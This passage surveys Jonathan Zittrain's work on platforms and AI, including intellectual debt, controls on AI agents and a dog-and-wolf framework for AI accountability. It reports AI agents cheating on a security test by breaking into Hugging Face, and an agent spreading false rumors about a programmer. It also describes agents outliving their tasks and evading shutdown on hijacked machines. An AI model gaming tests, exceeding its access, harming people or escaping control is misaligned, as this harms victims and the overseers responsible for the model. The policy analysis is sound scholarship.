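Zittrain was still pessimistic in *Law and Technology* (2009), where he called the previous 30 years of open computing an anomaly. Two years later he gave a more mixed assessment in an interview quoted in Memex's *Zittrain and contingent generativity*. He said the App Store had brought a "software renaissance" and that Apple seemed to control it with a light touch, but still kept out whole categories of software that threatened its business or its partners. He asked readers to imagine that Microsoft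 had allowed only its own browser on Windows and taken 30% of the price of every book people bought from Amazon through it.

The interview also weakens his original account of why people would accept closed devices. He said they liked the iPhone because it was elegant and reliable, and he treated protection from bad code as part of its appeal. No single disastrous attack drove people away from open computers. People bought phones as well as PCs, and most PCs still accept programs from anywhere.

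Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the commission Zittrain had complained about in 2011. Epic lost most of its claims, but the judge ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt for evading that order. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but left open the possibility that Apple could charge some commission. The case did not force Apple to allow rival app stores on American iPhones.

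The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platform companies to let people install apps and app stores from other sources. Apple opened iPhones in the EU to rival stores in March 2024, though it still checks those stores' apps before they can run. A similar Japanese law took full effect in December 2025. These laws come close to the platform neutrality Zittrain wanted in 2008, although they let the phone's maker block apps on security grounds.

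Google's Android has moved the other way. It has long let people install apps from outside Google's store, but in August 2025 Google announced that the developers of those apps would have to verify their identities, starting in four countries in September 2026. The company cited malware and fraud. After developers protested, Google promised that experienced users would still have a way to install unverified apps.

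## How did he come to artificial intelligence, and what does he argue about it?

Zittrain came to AI through his work on online platforms. In the mid-2010s he asked what Facebook and Google owed the people whose news and search results they arranged, and he later asked much the same question about the makers of AI. He had studied AI at Yale, but it became a main subject of his work only around 2017. He worries most about people depending on systems that nobody understands or is accountable for.

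### From platforms to AI

In April 2015 he gave a lecture called "Love the Processor, Hate the Process" to mark his appointment as George Bemis Professor. Harvard Law School reported that he described a moment of "existential angst" about AI, though his examples came from platforms, such as Facebook potentially swaying the 2016 presidential election or a Google search putting an anti-Semitic site at the top. When he asked the audience which cases went too far and called for intervention, they picked very few. He suggested that people are less inclined to change something they see as a tool, such as a web search, than a personalized service that feels like a friend.

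His remedy for platforms was to treat them as information fiduciaries, companies that hold people's data and owe those people duties of loyalty and care, as a doctor or lawyer does. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, coined the term. A mapping app with such a duty could use your location to plan a route, but could not send you past a restaurant that had paid for the detour. In 2016 Balkin and Zittrain proposed in *The Atlantic* that companies could accept these duties in exchange for a single federal standard in place of differing state privacy laws.

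In February 2019 Zittrain put the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in a recorded conversation at Harvard that also covered encryption and targeted advertising. Zuckerberg found the idea intuitive and said it matched how Facebook already thought about its work. His easy agreement suggests the label would change little unless a court or regulator could enforce it.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made a broader criticism that year. They doubted that Facebook could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, because its directors already owe duties to shareholders and the company makes its money by selling advertisers access to users. They also feared that the proposal would distract from limits on the size and business model of such companies.

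### The AI ethics initiative

By the time of the Zuckerberg interview, Zittrain's center had been working on AI for two years. In January 2017 the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab became the anchor institutions for a $27 million fund on the ethics and governance of AI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, whose board chair, John Palfrey, was a former executive director of the center, added $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

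Zittrain taught a course on the subject in 2018 with Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director. Their two institutions also ran Assembly, a fellowship that brought software developers and other professionals together for several months to study a problem and build something in response. Assembly began with digital security in 2017 and took up AI in 2018 and 2019. One team designed a "nutrition label" for datasets, so that people could check what was in the data before training a model on it.

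In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, argued in *The Intercept* that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict them. He thought academic centers had helped by treating voluntary principles as an alternative to regulation. His firsthand evidence came from the Media Lab, so it is weaker evidence about Harvard. But much of the fund's money came from people who had made fortunes in the industry.

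AI companies have since directly funded related work at Harvard. In December 2024 the law library started the Institutional Data Initiative, with money from Microsoft and OpenAI, to prepare library collections for AI training. The initiative released nearly a million public-domain books in June 2025.

### Intellectual debt

In July 2019 Zittrain published two essays on what he calls intellectual debt, which builds up when we rely on answers that work without knowing why. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, he said critics were right to focus on bias, mistakes and misuse, but that people should also worry about what will happen "when A.I. gets it right". He returned to the idea in January 2020 in his Tanner Lectures at Cambridge. Clare Hall, the host college, lists one lecture on governing platforms and one on machine learning. He published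 a longer version of the argument as a book chapter in 2022.

His main example is aspirin. Chemists discovered it in 1897, but by his account nobody explained how it works until 1995, though the pharmacologist John Vane had worked out much of it by 1971. People were right to take aspirin in the meantime, and Zittrain says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody understood it. But each unexplained drug makes it harder to predict what will happen when a patient takes several, and doctors often discover bad combinations only after the drugs are on sale.

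Machine learning produces this kind of answer in every field. A system trained on medical records may predict better than a good doctor which patients will survive the year, without any theory of the disease. The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* quotes Zittrain comparing machine learning's answers to those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, except that the machine's answers "appear to be consistently right".

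A system with no theory can fail unexpectedly. Google's image classifier had a good record on ordinary pictures, but MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and the classifier identified it as guacamole. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle that the software identified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain pointed out that similar tricks work on systems that classify skin lesions, and that someone might use them to collect insurance payments.

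Systems that work well alone can also go wrong together, even without machine learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking about $1.7 million and $2.1 million for a used book on fly genetics. The cheaper seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at 127.059% of the cheaper one. Each full round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $20 book passes $1.7 million in 48 rounds. Eisen guessed that the cheaper seller had the book and wanted to undercut the competition, while the other planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered.

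Zittrain worried most about AI's effect on science. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers alone. If funders also reward prediction, fewer researchers will look for explanations. He accepted unexplained answers for low-stakes uses such as pizza recipes, but he proposed a public "balance sheet" recording where people rely on them, so that researchers could start with the riskiest. Companies with systems in wide public use might have to deposit their data and algorithms with a university or another third party.

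The philosopher David Weinberger has suggested that some predictable things may have no simple theory behind them, in which case some intellectual debt would be permanent. Chatbots now give a reason for almost any answer, a development Zittrain did not anticipate in his 2019 account. The debt remains, because the stated reason may differ from what produced the answer.

### Controlling AI agents

In July 2024 Zittrain wrote an article for *The Atlantic* called "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". It begins with the flash crash of May 2010, when US share indices lost more than $1 trillion in value and mostly recovered, all within 36 minutes. Automated trading programs, each following its own rules, reacted to one another. Zittrain acknowledged in a podcast interview that October with the law professor Kevin Frazier, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, that investigators have disagreed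 about the exact cause (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

He told Frazier that three qualities make a system an agent, and that each is a matter of degree.

- It works out its own steps. The user supplies a general goal, and the system may choose means the user would never have approved.
- It acts outside the chat window. A model connected to other services can order a pizza or place a trade, so its words have effects without a person carrying them out.
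- It keeps running unattended. Someone can pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away, which Zittrain calls "set it and forget it".

The danger is greatest when a system has all three. Zittrain imagined someone paying $500 for an agent that would pose as hundreds of people and harass someone wherever their name appears online. The agent might continue long after its owner had forgotten the grudge. He compared abandoned agents to space junk, which collides with other junk and makes more of it.

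He proposed three kinds of control. An agent should owe its user the loyalty that a human agent owes a client. This duty extends the idea of information fiduciaries, and he thought it especially important for agents that are free to use, whose makers might earn money by steering the user's choices.

He took another control from the internet's design. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on how many machines may pass it along, so a misdirected packet cannot circulate forever. An agent would stop after a set number of steps and wait for a person to restart it. However, the packet limit works because every router enforces it, whatever the sender wants. Agents have no equivalent of a router, so the companies that run them would have to count the steps.

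The last control is a label, like a license plate, that identifies an agent's traffic and gives a way to reach whoever is behind it without publishing their name. A pizzeria that got an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabeled agent would have reason to be suspicious. Zittrain would encourage people to use labels by capping their liability if something goes wrong. A cap could leave victims short of compensation, and he did not say how high it should be.

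Zittrain connected agents to his 2008 book, and he was writing a sequel to it titled *Well, We Tried*. He still thought the open internet celebrated in the book had been worthwhile on balance, but said it was hard to get anyone to take responsibility for the harm. He wanted standards for agents before they became common, because adding labels later would be much harder.

In July 2025 he discussed AI agents with Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computer scientist who works at OpenAI, on the show *Before AGI*. The Berkman Klein Center quotes him asking what agents owe the people they talk to and what they owe society. These duties can conflict, as when a therapist's patient threatens someone. getAbstract, which summarizes books and talks, reports that Zittrain has suggested giving agents duties like a therapist's or lawyer's, including a duty to report threats to others. He also proposed dials that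 would let users set a model's priorities, with separate settings for what they want now and what they would like to want. A company that profits from keeping people talking has little reason to offer a setting for what users would like to want.

### The canine framework

In March 2026 Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, the Berkman Klein Center's chief AI scientist, held a two-day workshop at Harvard on protocols and institutions for AI agents. The center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) compares the moment to the internet's move from research network to mainstream use 25 years earlier. The participants discussed how closely to tether agents to the people who create them, whether agents need license plates, and what to do about large teams of agents that could influence markets or elections.

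Zittrain and Joseph also teach a course, "Agentic AI and the Law", with Jordi Weinstock, a law school lecturer. The three gave Anthropic detailed comments on the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Their best-known joint work classifies AI systems by comparing them to dogs and their wild relatives.

The original idea was Weinstock's, and in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he traces it to a reading group on autonomous vehicles that he led eight years earlier. He wanted students to consider who is responsible when something that isn't human hurts someone. If a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but if a wolf bites you, there is nobody to sue. He, Zittrain and Joseph later expanded the idea into a framework with two measures, how dangerous a system is and whether someone can be held accountable for it.

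| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honor; a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code; an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
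| Wolf | High | No | An agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet; a future network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the classes call for different rules. A Pomeranian's owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, and a hospital or manufacturer can be liable when one causes injury. Society mostly tolerates foxes, although a developer who knowingly shares a malicious model could still be liable. Wolves are the hard case, because under existing law the victim may have no one to hold responsible.

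Farrar's article gives a real case as one version of the wolf. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the break-in was eventually traced to OpenAI, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note in an article on infrastructure for agents. OpenAI lost control of its agents but remained accountable for them, so they look more like escaped pit bulls than wolves. The framework's idea of domestication combines control with accountability, but this case shows that a company can be accountable for a system it doesn't control.

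Weinstock says people find it hardest to accept that a true wolf could exist, because the law normally traces an agent's acts back to a principal, the person it acts for. He expects thousands of layers of agents giving one another tasks, until nobody can connect any harm they cause to a human decision. He also thinks some agents will outlive their tasks, like stray dogs.

The framework draws on medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners and had wolves killed. Weinstock would rather tame AI wolves, the agents with no identifiable owner, than destroy them. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital collar identifying its owner, while a shop might let such an agent browse but not buy. He would also consider giving some AI systems limited legal personhood so that people could sue them.

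The opposing view is that existing law and better engineering are enough, because whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, however many layers of software are added. Hadfield and colleagues argue that tort, property and corporate law can hold people accountable for what agents do without giving rights to AI. They warn that AI personhood could let a company shift its liability onto an agent. Their engineering proposals include a registry that links each agent to a legal person and reveals the name only when necessary. Developers could also train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human has explicitly told them to make one.

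Existing law leaves some questions open. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a 2024 report that Zittrain recommends from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, asks how courts should treat an agent's "state of mind" and apply the rules on principals. The larger disagreement is about how often an owner will be impossible to find. A registry would make many owners traceable, but people with something to hide would have little reason to register their agents. Hadfield and her co-authors accept that an agent without a principal might run on poorly monitored machines to avoid detection.

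Joseph doubts that people could simply switch such an agent off. They would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it was running on, and be able to force a shutdown. It might be running abroad, or on many hijacked computers at once. He also told Farrar (2026), in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, that the comparison with animals has limits. People tend to picture one animal attacking someone, whereas a swarm of agents could do serious harm even if each posed little risk. This is a problem for the framework because each agent in the swarm might count as a fox.

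### AI companies, government and self-improvement

Zittrain still compares AI with the internet. In April 2026 he told Farrar that the US government had built or heavily regulated many earlier technologies, including interstate highways, aviation and broadcasting. AI has developed more like the internet. Public money supported some of the early science, private companies commercialized it, and the government became just another customer. He saw this as an advantage for people who distrust official control over speech, but thought it made it less clear who would look after the public interest.

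He gave software security as an example. Companies that write insecure programs don't pay the full cost of the break-ins that follow, and he regards this as the kind of market failure governments normally address. If AI made it much easier to find and exploit flaws, he thought lawmakers might become more willing to intervene. He also said that the largest social media platforms could now afford to look for unlawful content and pay damages when they fail, and he thought AI makers had an even weaker case for immunity.

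That October, Mulcahy (2026), in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, asked Zittrain about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one. Zittrain compared it to tracing a family tree from parents to grandparents and so on. Each system might also redefine "better" for the next, and after a few generations the result could be very different from what people started with. He thought this also showed how hard the process would be to start.

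He described two views of whether it could happen soon. Skeptics think large language models match patterns in what people have already done, and so can't make the conceptual leaps that a better design requires, unless more computing power and memory are all it takes. Others think the models have absorbed enough human ideas to test many new designs quickly, including some quite unlike their own. A model that learned to act in the world and adjust to the results might then build a better successor. Zittrain did not choose between these views, but said that anyone with a firm timetable "strikes me as deluded or selling something".
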